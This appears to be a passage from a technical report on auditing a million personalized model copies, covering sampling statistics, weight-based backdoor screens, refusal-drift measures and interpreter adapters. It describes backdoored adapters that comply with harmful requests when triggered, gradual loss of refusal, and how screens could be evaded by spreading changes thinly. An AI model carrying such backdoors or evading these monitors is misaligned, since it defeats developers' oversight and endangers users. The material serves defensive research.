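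Users who refuse an audit are a more serious problem. In the HIV survey, 19 of 244 women refused the test. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to participants who resembled those women in age, education and other respects, which raised the estimate only from 2.4% to 2.5%. This method assumes that people who refuse are otherwise like similar people who agree. That assumption probably fails for someone who has deliberately removed safety refusals from their copy and has a reason to keep auditors away. If 10% of users opt out and hold half of the 100 unsafe copies, a sample of 29,500 from the remaining users has an 81% chance of catching at least one, down from 95% if no one opts out. The claim should therefore cover only copies that were open to audit, unless the developer makes auditing a condition of personalization.

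Copies can also change between the draw and the test. If the audit takes a month and the developer retrains every copy weekly, the results mix four or more versions of the fleet and don't describe the fleet at any one time. The developer can avoid this by saving the selected adapters at a fixed moment and testing the saved files. At 8.4 MB each, 30,000 adapters take about 250 GB. Saving them also keeps a copy in the sample if the developer withdraws it after a complaint. Replacing that copy with another would bias the sample, because the audit is meant to find copies like it.

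## Screening every adapter by statistics of its weights

A random sample of 30,000 copies leaves 970,000 untested. The developer can check those without running them, by calculating statistics from the weights in each adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) describes a statistic that takes less than a second per adapter on one processor core, so 100 cores could screen a million adapters in under three hours.

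Most weight screens check for backdoors, which are planted behaviors that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a behavioral test. Researchers call an adapter with a backdoor "poisoned." The research mostly concerns adapters that strangers upload to public websites. In a personalized fleet, the developer trains every adapter itself, so a backdoor would more likely come from text that an outsider slipped into a user's messages or documents.

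### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces each adapter to 20 numbers, all from the model's 21st layer. The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, using four weight matrices called the query, key, value and output projections. The adapter adds a separate weight difference, ΔW = BA, to each matrix.

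The screen starts from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the weight difference ΔW, which measure how much ΔW stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If ΔW has rank r, at most r singular values are above zero.

Calculating them from the full matrix would be slow, so the method first shrinks the problem. QR factorization writes a tall matrix as the product of a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length one, and a small square matrix R:

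B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying the pieces back together gives

ΔW = BA = Q_B M Q_Aᵀ, where M = R_B R_Aᵀ

The two Q matrices preserve lengths, so all the stretching happens in the core matrix M, which has the same nonzero singular values as ΔW. At rank 16, M holds 256 numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in ΔW for a model of width 4,096.

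Five statistics then describe each ΔW:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²), which measures the overall size of the change;
- the concentration, σ₁/(σ₁ + … + σ_r);
- the spectral entropy, H = −Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ, where πⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of all the singular values;
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are far more extreme than the rest.

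The first four come from M. The kurtosis requires rebuilding ΔW in full.

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the change is spread over its directions. The next table shows three made-up weight differences of rank 4.

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Concentration | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 7.2 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 14, 2, 2, 2 | 14.4 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

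In the first row every share is 0.25, and the entropy is −4 × 0.25 × ln 0.25 = 1.39, the highest possible value for four directions. In the second row the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 4 for the first row and about 2.6 for the second. The third row doubles every singular value, which doubles the size of the change but leaves its concentration and entropy the same.

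Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected poisoned adapters to have high concentration and low entropy, because a simple rule linking one trigger to one response could dominate the weight difference.

Four matrices with five statistics each give the 20 numbers, x₁ to x₂₀. After putting them on a common scale, a logistic regression combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = 1/(1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b)))

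Fitting the regression means choosing w₁ to w₂₀ and b so that poisoned adapters get high scores and benign ones get low scores. The screen flags any adapter whose score reaches a threshold. A fifth of the calibration adapters are held out from the fitting to set this threshold. If the benign and poisoned scores among them don't overlap, the threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest benign score to the lowest poisoned score.

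### The test on three model families

The researchers fitted a separate detector for each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B) and calibrated each detector on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters. The benign adapters came from eight public datasets, including Alpaca, Dolly and collections of math problems and code, with 50 from each dataset. Each poisoned adapter had one of two kinds of trigger, a rare token or an ordinary-looking phrase.

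The test used 50 new benign adapters and 50 new poisoned ones per base model. Each detector classified all 100 correctly.

No single statistic would have done as well. The researchers measured each statistic's AUC (the same as the AUROC used earlier for the auditing agent), where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over the four matrices, the two measures of size scored 0.57 to 0.65, and the other three statistics scored 0.75 to 0.98. The best statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so a developer who changes the base model has to refit the detector.

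The adapters were also simpler than most personal ones. They had rank 16 and appear to have changed only the layer that the screen examines. A user's adapter normally changes many layers, so a backdoor might leave little trace in any one of them.

### What 50 benign adapters can show

A screen that makes no errors on a small test could still raise many false alarms in a large fleet. The formula for a random sample in which every copy passes applies here. At 95% confidence, 50 benign adapters with no alarms are consistent with a false positive rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8%. In a fleet of 1,000,000 copies, that rate would produce about 58,000 false alarms. Even if the screen caught all 100 unsafe copies, only about one flag in 580 would be correct. The true rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below 0.01%, or 100 false alarms, would take about 30,000 benign adapters with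 no alarms. By the same calculation, the screen's sensitivity could be as low as 94%, even though it detected all 50 poisoned adapters.

These limits assume that each adapter is an independent test. The 50 benign test adapters were trained on only four datasets, all of which were also used to train calibration adapters with different random seeds. If adapters trained on the same dataset tend to get similar scores, the test is closer to four observations than to 50. With four observations and no alarms, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 53%.

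A million users' private data would vary much more than eight public datasets. Some innocent habits might resemble a backdoor. If someone ends every work email with the same legal notice, their copy will learn a simple rule linking one kind of input to one fixed output, which is the pattern the screen looks for. Nobody has tested whether the screen flags such copies.

The developer could count the flags by running the screen on the whole fleet. If the screen flags 58,000 copies and only about 100 copies in the fleet are unsafe, nearly all the flags must be false. The developer couldn't measure sensitivity this way, because it wouldn't know how many unsafe copies the screen had passed.

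The experiment also included no attempts to evade the screen. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it might spread a malicious change more thinly, though this might make the backdoor less effective. The reported accuracy therefore applies to attackers who don't know that anyone is checking the weights.

### When the base model or the rank changes

Lelle tested a simpler screen on adapters trained to recognize prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions). The adapters changed seven matrices in each of 28 layers, 196 in total. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of ΔW by the square root of the number of entries to make matrices of different sizes comparable. The screening statistic is the standard deviation of these 196 values, which is high when training has changed some matrices much more than others.

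On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the statistic was higher for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the four clean ones, for an AUC of 1.000. On the 7B version, the AUC fell to 0.65. The next table gives the ranges of the statistic, in units of 10⁻⁴, and the result of applying the threshold from the first experiment (1.052) to every group.

| Base model and rank | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | Flagged |
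|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.024–1.052 (4 adapters) | 1.062–1.119 (30) | the 30 poisoned |
| 1.5B, rank 8 | 0.775–0.813 (3) | 0.829–0.855 (3) | none |
| 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.255–1.281 (3) | 1.304–1.343 (3) | all six |
| 7B, rank 16 | 0.578–0.632 (4) | 0.573–0.642 (19) | none |

The failure across ranks is easy to fix. Clean and poisoned adapters still separate perfectly within each rank. An adapter's accompanying file normally states its rank, so a developer can set a separate threshold for each rank. If every adapter in a fleet has the same rank, one threshold is enough.

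The failure on the 7B model is harder to repair because the scores of clean and poisoned adapters overlap. Lelle traced the overlap to the random seed. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that standard deviation on the 7B model. Every 7B adapter trained with seed 42, including the clean one, scored higher than every adapter trained with seed 1, poisoned or not. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried on this model had an AUC above 0.70, and the best caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

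A developer that trains the whole fleet could give every adapter the same starting values, which might remove some of this noise. But Lelle's adapters had all trained for 200 steps on nearly the same examples. Users in a real fleet supply different amounts and kinds of data, so a screen based on norms might mainly flag the adapters of the heaviest users.

A third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave a different result again. The standard deviation of the norms was nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.56, but their mean perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. With groups this small, a statistic unrelated to poisoning would separate them perfectly by chance one time in 20, and Lelle had 19 candidate statistics.

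The two papers also disagree about what a backdoor looks like in the weights. The table compares the AUC of similar statistics on models from the Qwen 2.5 family.

| Statistic | Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, 3B | Lelle, 1.5B | Lelle, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Entropy | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Concentration | 0.83 | 0.52–0.64 | at most 0.70 |

The papers average their statistics differently, and their adapters changed different parts of the model for different tasks, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the norm was the weakest of the three statistics in one experiment and nearly perfect in another. The mark a backdoor leaves probably depends on how the adapter was trained and which parts of the model it changed, so a developer would have to test which statistic works on its own fleet.

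Lelle's behavioral test transferred better. It put about 40 phrases in front of the test inputs and checked whether any changed an adapter's answers unusually often. Using the threshold from the 1.5B model, it correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters that Lelle tested this way. Each of those groups had only one clean adapter, so the result is stronger evidence of sensitivity than of a low false-alarm rate.

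On the 1.5B model, the behavioral test caught only 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, and the weight statistic caught the rest. But a developer can't count on this at other sizes, because on the 7B model the weight statistic added nothing to the behavioral test.

### A classifier trained on the weights themselves

An earlier screen, *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024), uses a neural network to choose the statistics. PEFTGuard rebuilds ΔW for the query and value projections in every layer and stacks the matrices into one array. For Llama-2-7B, the array holds 64 matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about a billion in total. The network, a convolutional type often used on images, then condenses the array and classifies the adapter as benign or backdoored.

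To train and test this classifier, the researchers built 13,300 adapters covering several base models, datasets and kinds of trigger. The classifier was at least 98% accurate on the kinds of trigger it was trained on. In one experiment, 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy.

Detection was much less accurate on unfamiliar triggers. The researchers trained classifiers on one of four kinds of trigger and tested each on the other three. Accuracy was 95% in one of the 12 combinations and between 50% and 64% in the other 11, where guessing would give 50%. The AUC in those 11 ranged from 0.66 to 0.97, so the scores often still ranked poisoned adapters above benign ones, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Training on three kinds of trigger and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

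A change of training method could even reverse the scores. A classifier trained on standard LoRA adapters had an AUC of zero on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. It scored every benign adapter as more suspicious than every poisoned one. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier. These limits matter less to a developer that trains every copy in the same way from one base model, but that developer still has to anticipate the kinds of backdoor that might appear.

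### Screening for lost refusal

Most of the unsafe copies in a personalized fleet may have no trigger. Ordinary training can gradually weaken refusal, and a backdoor detector won't necessarily pick up that change.

The detector may even have been fitted to pass adapters that weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. In the experiment by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, a quarter of the benign calibration adapters were trained on Alpaca and Dolly, the two datasets that made models comply with more harmful requests in tests by Qi and colleagues. Puertolas Merenciano's team labeled these adapters benign because they had no trigger, and did not test whether models using them still refused harmful requests.

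Paul (2026) trained a screen on weakened safety in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten were healthy adapters trained on good answers. Eight were trained to prefer the harmful answer in a pair, and six to prefer the unhelpful one. Most of the others were made without training, by writing a chosen direction directly into the weights.

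Paul's screen used norms, entropy and similar statistics from every layer, along with the direction of the weight change. The SVD (singular value decomposition) of ΔW gives a direction for each singular value as well as its size, and the screen compared these directions with those of an average healthy adapter. Direction had the most influence on the score, about 30 times as much as size. In an earlier pilot, the overall statistics of the most heavily trained harmful adapter were within 4% of the healthy average, even though its behavior had changed the most. A screen that used only a few averages for the whole adapter could easily have missed it.

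The screen perfectly separated healthy from altered adapters in a test of 11, but it may have detected the training method. The healthy adapters had learned by imitation, and most of the altered ones by comparing pairs of answers. The screen also gave high scores to the adapters trained to be unhelpful, although they complied with 15% of harmful requests, not much more than the 11% for healthy adapters. Those trained to prefer harmful answers complied with 27%. Comparing the two altered groups is fairer because they shared a training method and differed only in their data. The screen also separated them perfectly, but on only five test adapters.

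Paul also compared the screen's scores with the share of harmful requests that each of 24 adapters fulfilled. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree exactly. Most of this correlation came from the difference between the healthy group, with scores near zero, and the altered groups, with scores near one. Within the group trained on harmful answers, the score was a poor indicator of how harmful an adapter was, but the Frobenius norm ranked the adapters almost perfectly. These adapters differed mainly in how long they had trained, so the norm may be a good guide to harmfulness only when the kind of change is already known.

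The screen failed on every adapter made without training, rating them all healthier than the trained harmful ones. Those adapters produced gibberish, so the screen might not fail on working copies made by another method. A more worrying gap for a personalized fleet is that every harmful adapter was made on purpose, and Paul tested none that had become less safe through training on ordinary data.

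Other evidence suggests that a spectral screen can miss lost refusal. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly each adapter's singular values were spread, and calibrated the measure on 75 benign adapters. At a 5% false positive rate, it flagged only 3 of 14 adapters whose lost refusal had resisted repair. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary training runs with no attempt at concealment.

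No published screen appears to have been trained on copies that lost refusal through ordinary personal use. A developer could start one with the pilot described earlier, which would provide 300 copies with measured failure rates, all trained by the same method. The screen would predict each copy's failure rate from its weight statistics rather than classify it as safe or unsafe, so it could learn from small differences even if the pilot included no unsafe copy. For a fair test, the developer would have to exclude both copies of a user's model from the fitting whenever it tested on either one. The predictions would be least reliable for copies much worse than any in the pilot, which the developer most needs to find.

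## Working out what a weight difference does

When a screen flags an adapter, the auditor learns that its weights are unusual but not what they do. The cause might be a backdoor, a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests, or just a user with an odd writing style. Most methods for finding out require running the adapted model as well as reading its weights.

### Finding inputs that use the new weights

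The singular value decomposition splits a weight difference into separate pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each piece responds to one direction in the matrix's input, vᵢ, and adds to the matrix's output along one direction, uᵢ. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) proposes that the output directions with the largest singular values correspond to behaviors that fine-tuning added. If so, an input that sets off one of these behaviors should push the copy's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) unusually far along one of these directions.

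The method has three steps:

- Take the top 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, the attention output projection and the last matrix of the layer's feed-forward part.
- Run ordinary conversations through the copy, and record the lowest and highest cosine between any token's activation and each direction.
- Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

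The auditor doesn't need the training data or any examples of the backdoor, but does need activations, which come only from running the copy.

The false positive rate depends on how many conversations set the ranges. Suppose n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction. The next ordinary input is as likely as any of the others to have the highest value of all n, so it falls above the range with probability 1/n, and below it with the same probability. With t ranges, the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n.

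For a 32-layer model, the method uses about 2,300 ranges, because it skips the last three layers and keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. After 45,000 conversations, the upper limit on the rate is about 10%. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an odd input tends to fall outside several ranges at once.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. They used 50,000 public conversations to set the ranges and measure false positives.

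| How the model acquired the backdoor | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the response | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 97–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, multiple triggers | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The triggers in the second row included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and had probably already widened the ranges. The figures rose only to 53% and 70% for a new model with rarer triggers, so common words explain just part of the problem. In another experiment, the method flagged 36% to 95% of responses about subjects that developers had trained three models to forget.

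An auditor can also use these directions to explore a model without looking for a particular trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarize the most extreme ones for each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emojis, compared with one or two for the other models. In a follow-up test on 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emojis in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

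A monitor can miss a trigger that appeared while it was setting the ranges, because it then treats that trigger as normal. Exploration has the opposite weakness and can't find a trigger that never appeared, because there is no extreme conversation to read.

Gradual loss of refusal is harder to detect than a backdoor because the method takes its normal ranges from the copy's own activations, not the base model's. If a copy complies with harmful requests in general, and the conversations that set the ranges include such requests, its compliance will look normal. The method also examines only two matrices per layer. If a fleet's adapters change only the query and value projections, ΔW is zero in the two matrices the method examines, and the auditor would have to adapt it to other matrices.

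### Training an adapter to describe the change

A description of the change, such as "this copy no longer refuses questions about poisons", would be more useful than a list of unusual inputs. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces diff interpretation tuning, which trains a second adapter to produce such descriptions. The developer adds this adapter to a fine-tuned model and asks the combined model what changed.

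To train the interpreter, the developer first chooses many different changes and writes a correct description yᵢ of each. It then fine-tunes the base model separately for each change, which gives a set of weight differences Δθᵢ. Finally, it trains one interpreter A across all of them, so that each combined model answers the question q with the right description:

minimize over A: (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | q; θ + Δθᵢ + A)

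Only A changes during this last stage. The test is whether A also produces correct descriptions of weight differences outside its training set.

In the first experiment, each fine-tuned model mentioned a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when a message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the interpreter on 4,660 rank-1 adapters and tested it on 100 others by asking "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. Average scores ranged from 4.1 to 4.8 across five base models with one to eight billion weights.

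Behavioral tests did much worse without the code. A test that asked 20 ordinary questions and had another model guess the topic scored between 1.4 and 2.1. An agent based on GPT-5.1, which could send 20 messages to both the fine-tuned and base models, scored even lower.

The second experiment tested more complicated descriptions. Each model learned from 100 news stories based on one headline, without seeing the headline, and the interpreter had to recover that headline. The interpreter's average scores were 4.2 and 4.6 on two base models, compared with 3.7 and 4.1 for asking the fine-tuned model for a story and summarizing it.

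An interpreter trained on rank-1 adapters also worked at higher ranks. The next table gives its average scores on hidden topics.

| Weight difference tested | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Rank 8 | 4.67 | 4.88 |
| Rank 64 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |

The answers averaged 2.75, but 31% got the highest score and 43% got the lowest. A fleet of adapters avoids this problem as long as all the copies use LoRA.

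The interpreter failed on kinds of change it wasn't trained on. One trained on hidden topics scored 1.3 and 1.1 on news headlines with the two models, and one trained on headlines scored 1.2 on hidden topics with both. Goel and colleagues also trained an interpreter to report the secret code instead of the topic, and it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of the five models. So an auditor might learn that a copy has a hidden behavior without learning what triggers it.

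### Broader training and unplanned changes

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) addressed the first failure with a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and about 600 fine-tuned models with many kinds of implanted behavior. They also added a training stage that favors accurate descriptions over invented ones. Model size had the largest effect. In a separate experiment with the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new examples of familiar kinds of behavior rose from 38% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77% for one with 14 billion.

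On AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors, an auditing agent succeeded 59% of the time with the interpreter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that examines a model's internal workings. The agent made ten guesses per model and succeeded if any was right, so a developer would still have to check the guesses.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the interpreter on nine models they had trained to comply with harmful requests only when the requests were in code. With five guesses per model, the interpreter identified the lost refusal 58% of the time, although it did not mention the code.

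Researchers implanted all these behaviors deliberately, but a personal copy may lose its refusals by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied accidental changes in 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face. They scored the models and their base models on 1,523 harmful prompts in 13 categories, then trained an interpreter to report whether each fine-tuned model had become safer or riskier in each category. The interpreter also worked to some extent on models and categories left out of its training.

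They also changed how the interpreter reads a copy. A standard interpreter adds its own output to the copy's, and its weights receive only the layer's input x. The new version receives the base model's output and the adapter's output separately:

h = W₀x + B[A₁(W₀x); A₂(ΔWx)]

The semicolon means the two results are stacked into one vector. The formula omits a step that puts them on a common scale. This design generally gave better results than the standard one, probably because the interpreter directly receives what the fine-tuning contributed.

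Public models still differ from copies trained on one person's messages, so the 300 copies from the pilot would provide a closer training set. Even then, the interpreter might describe the most obvious change, such as the user's job or sense of humor, unless its training focused on safety.

### How far the refusal direction has moved

An auditor interested only in refusal can compare the refusal direction r (the harmful-minus-harmless difference in activations described earlier) in the copy and the base model. This gives two measures of drift:

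rotation = cos(r_copy, r_base), relative length = |r_copy|/|r_base|

A smaller length means that the model separates harmful and harmless prompts less strongly.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured both after training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Some runs used only the data for these tasks. Others mixed in safety examples (replay) and trained the model to imitate safe answers, match the base model's outputs on those examples, or both. The attack success rate is the share of 240 harmful requests that the final model fulfilled. The table shows averages over three task orders.

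| Model and training | Cosine with base | Length | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, before training | 1.00 | 2.89 | 52.1% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.74 | 2.08 | 69.6% |
| Mistral, safe answers | 0.72 | 2.44 | 1.0% |
| Mistral, base outputs | 0.98 | 2.92 | 46.7% |
| Mistral, both | 0.96 | 2.85 | 7.1% |
| Llama, before training | 1.00 | 2.77 | 5.8% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.89 | 2.43 | 38.3% |
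| Llama, safe answers | 0.83 | 2.51 | 1.2% |
| Llama, base outputs | 0.99 | 2.79 | 4.9% |
| Llama, both | 0.99 | 2.76 | 1.4% |

The cosine doesn't distinguish a loss of safety from a gain. Mistral's refusal direction turned by about 43 degrees after ordinary training, which raised attack success to 70%, and by about 44 degrees after training on safe answers, which lowered it to 1%. The direction's length shrank in both cases.

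Further training can also make a model's refusals stop depending on the measured direction. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama but only 6% in the version trained on safe answers, so nearly all of that version's refusals depended on something other than the measured direction.

A fleet whose copies were all trained with the same method may give clearer results. But the table contains averages for whole methods, so it can't show whether the most rotated copies within one method are the least safe. *Safety Direction Adapter* also reports public models whose refusal directions had barely moved even though their overall performance on safety and other tests had fallen substantially. This could happen if, as *RefusalGuard* (2026) suggests, harmful prompts activate the refusal direction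 less strongly after fine-tuning, even when the direction itself stays the same.

The relationship between weight differences and behavior may also change during training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* tracked how far the weights of Qwen3-8B moved along a "danger" direction as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. Early on, this distance rose quickly from 0 to 6, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later, the score fell below 1. An auditor who extrapolated from the early stage would have underestimated the damage.

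### Comparing activations and reading the weights

When the auditor doesn't know which behavior to look for, it can compare the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text. A crosscoder is a network that learns a list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each pair of activations from a few of them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the input as the two activations joined into one vector. A feature that helps rebuild only the fine-tuned half may represent something that fine-tuning added, and a researcher can study the text that activates it.

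*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that this can miss the most important features because training rewards features that help rebuild both halves, so features specific to one model tend to be lost. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* argues for looking for backdoors directly in the difference between the activations. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) changes the crosscoder so that it can find the effects of narrow fine-tuning from text unrelated to the training task. With all these methods, a feature for a rare trigger can appear only if the text includes that trigger.

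Another tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that answers questions about activations copied into it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes one that reads activations from every layer of another model for up to 2,048 tokens of a conversation. The developer can train the oracle once, but has to run each personalized model on text that reveals the behavior.

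Classifiers that use only the weights need less compute but are less informative. *W2T* (2026) uses the weights alone to predict features of an adapter's training data, and even the adapter's accuracy on science questions. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identifies the subject area of the training data, but more reliably from activations and generated text than from weight statistics. This is also a privacy problem, because a user's adapter file may reveal what the user writes about.

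Training a detector may not require harmful examples. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a screen for adapters that make image generators produce child sexual abuse material. It trains its classifier only on benign adapters, for example to distinguish adult subjects from children. A similar approach might help a developer detect copies of a model that give weapons instructions without first training some to do so.

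### What could run on a million copies

The main practical difference is how much work each method requires for every copy.

| Method | Work for each copy | Labeled data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight classifier | Read the adapter | Adapters of known types | A category chosen in advance |
| Interpreter adapter | Generate at least one short answer | Hundreds or thousands of adapters with descriptions | A description in words |
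| Refusal direction | Collect activations on about 200 prompts | Harmful and harmless prompts | Rotation and length |
| *Watch the Weights* | Collect activations on tens of thousands of conversations | None | Unusual inputs and their themes |
| Crosscoder | Run both models and train a network | None | Features for a person to interpret |

Using an interpreter to ask every copy in the example fleet one question would produce a million short answers, compared with 330 million responses for Qi and colleagues' list of instructions. By Goel and colleagues' figures, fine-tuning the 4,660 adapters in the interpreter's training set would cost about $110 for an eight-billion-weight model, not counting the text used to train them or the interpreter's own training.

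False descriptions could be a much bigger problem. When Shenoy and colleagues tested models with other hidden behaviors, 15.8% of the interpreter's answers wrongly reported sandbagging, or deliberately poor performance. If ordinary copies produced false reports at that rate, asking each of a million copies one question would produce about 158,000 false reports.

Measuring the refusal direction with 224 prompts per copy, the number Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, would take 224 million prompts for a fleet of a million copies, but the developer would not have to generate or judge any responses. *Watch the Weights* would need 50 billion conversations to set its normal ranges, at 50,000 per copy. The developer could instead set the ranges from each user's own requests, but after 1,000 requests the formula's upper limit on the false positive rate would still be above 100%. A crosscoder needs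 a separate training run for each copy, so it is practical only for a few copies that other tests have already flagged.

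## Using screening results to decide which copies to test

Behavioral tests are more informative than a screen but too slow to run on a million copies. A screen can cover every adapter, though it makes many mistakes. In a two-phase audit, the auditor screens the whole fleet, then runs many of the behavioral tests on the copies that the screen flags.

Suppose a screen has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. No published screen has achieved these rates on copies that stopped refusing requests they should refuse after ordinary use. The screen would divide the example fleet as follows.

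| | Copies | Unsafe copies | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flagged | 10,079 | 80 | 1 in 126 |
| Not flagged | 989,921 | 20 | about 1 in 49,500 |

The same number of copies drawn at random would include about one unsafe copy, so the screen makes each behavioral test about 79 times as likely to be run on an unsafe copy. Most of that advantage comes from the low false positive rate. If that rate were 5%, the screen would flag about 50,000 copies, and the advantage would fall to 16 times.

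The auditor still has to find the 80 unsafe copies among the 10,079 flagged. The auditing agent described earlier, with a sensitivity of 56.2% and a false positive rate of 1%, would detect about 45 of them and raise 100 false alarms. The 35 it missed and the 20 the screen missed would stay in service, for a total of 55 unsafe copies. The developer could instead withdraw every flagged copy without testing it, which would remove all 80, but 9,999 users would lose a safe copy.

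### What the screen leaves behind

The number of unsafe copies in the flagged group doesn't show how many are outside it. A screen that catches 80 unsafe copies may have missed 20 or 2,000. To make a claim about the unflagged copies, the auditor needs to test a random sample of them.

By the zero-failure formula, an auditor who runs about 30,000 perfect tests on unflagged copies and finds no failures can set an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the prevalence of unsafe copies in that group, or about 99 copies. The auditor would need the same number of tests without a screen. The screen can lower the number of unsafe copies left in the fleet, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed to support a given limit.

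Repairing the flagged copies makes the fleet more likely to pass. If the developer repairs the 80 flagged unsafe copies and 20 unsafe copies remain, a sample of 29,500 unflagged copies has a 55% chance of containing none of them, compared with 5% for a sample of the same size from the whole fleet before the repairs.

As before, a test that misses some unsafe copies requires a larger sample. The increase could be greater here, because a change too subtle for the screen may also be harder for the agent to detect. If the agent caught only 30% of the unsafe copies in this group, the auditor would need to test about 98,000 copies.

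### Sampling with unequal chances

The auditor can combine the results from both groups into one estimate for the whole fleet. Before the draw, the auditor gives each copy i a chance of selection, qᵢ, which is higher for copies that look suspicious. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952, then corrects for the unequal chances:

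U = Σ yᵢ/qᵢ, summed over the tested copies

Here yᵢ is 1 if copy i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and U is the estimated number of unsafe copies in the fleet. An unsafe copy that had a 1 in 30 chance of selection counts as 30.

Suppose a fleet has four copies and the screen flags one. The auditor always tests the flagged copy, so its q is 1, and tests one of the other three at random, so each of those has a q of 1/3. If the flagged copy and one unflagged copy are unsafe, the estimate is 1 + 3 = 4 when the auditor draws the unsafe unflagged copy and 1 when the auditor draws either of the others. The three draws are equally likely, so the average estimate is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2, which is the true number of unsafe copies.

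This works for any set of positive chances. Copy i adds yᵢ/qᵢ to the estimate with probability qᵢ, so it adds yᵢ on average.

In the example fleet, suppose the auditor tests all 10,079 flagged copies and 29,500 unflagged ones, and the tests make no errors. Each unsafe copy found in the unflagged group adds 33.6 to the estimated number of unsafe copies. The estimate is 80 if the auditor finds no unsafe copies in that group, 114 if the auditor finds one, and 147 if the auditor finds two. It averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 26, compared with about 49 for a simple random sample using the same total number of tests.

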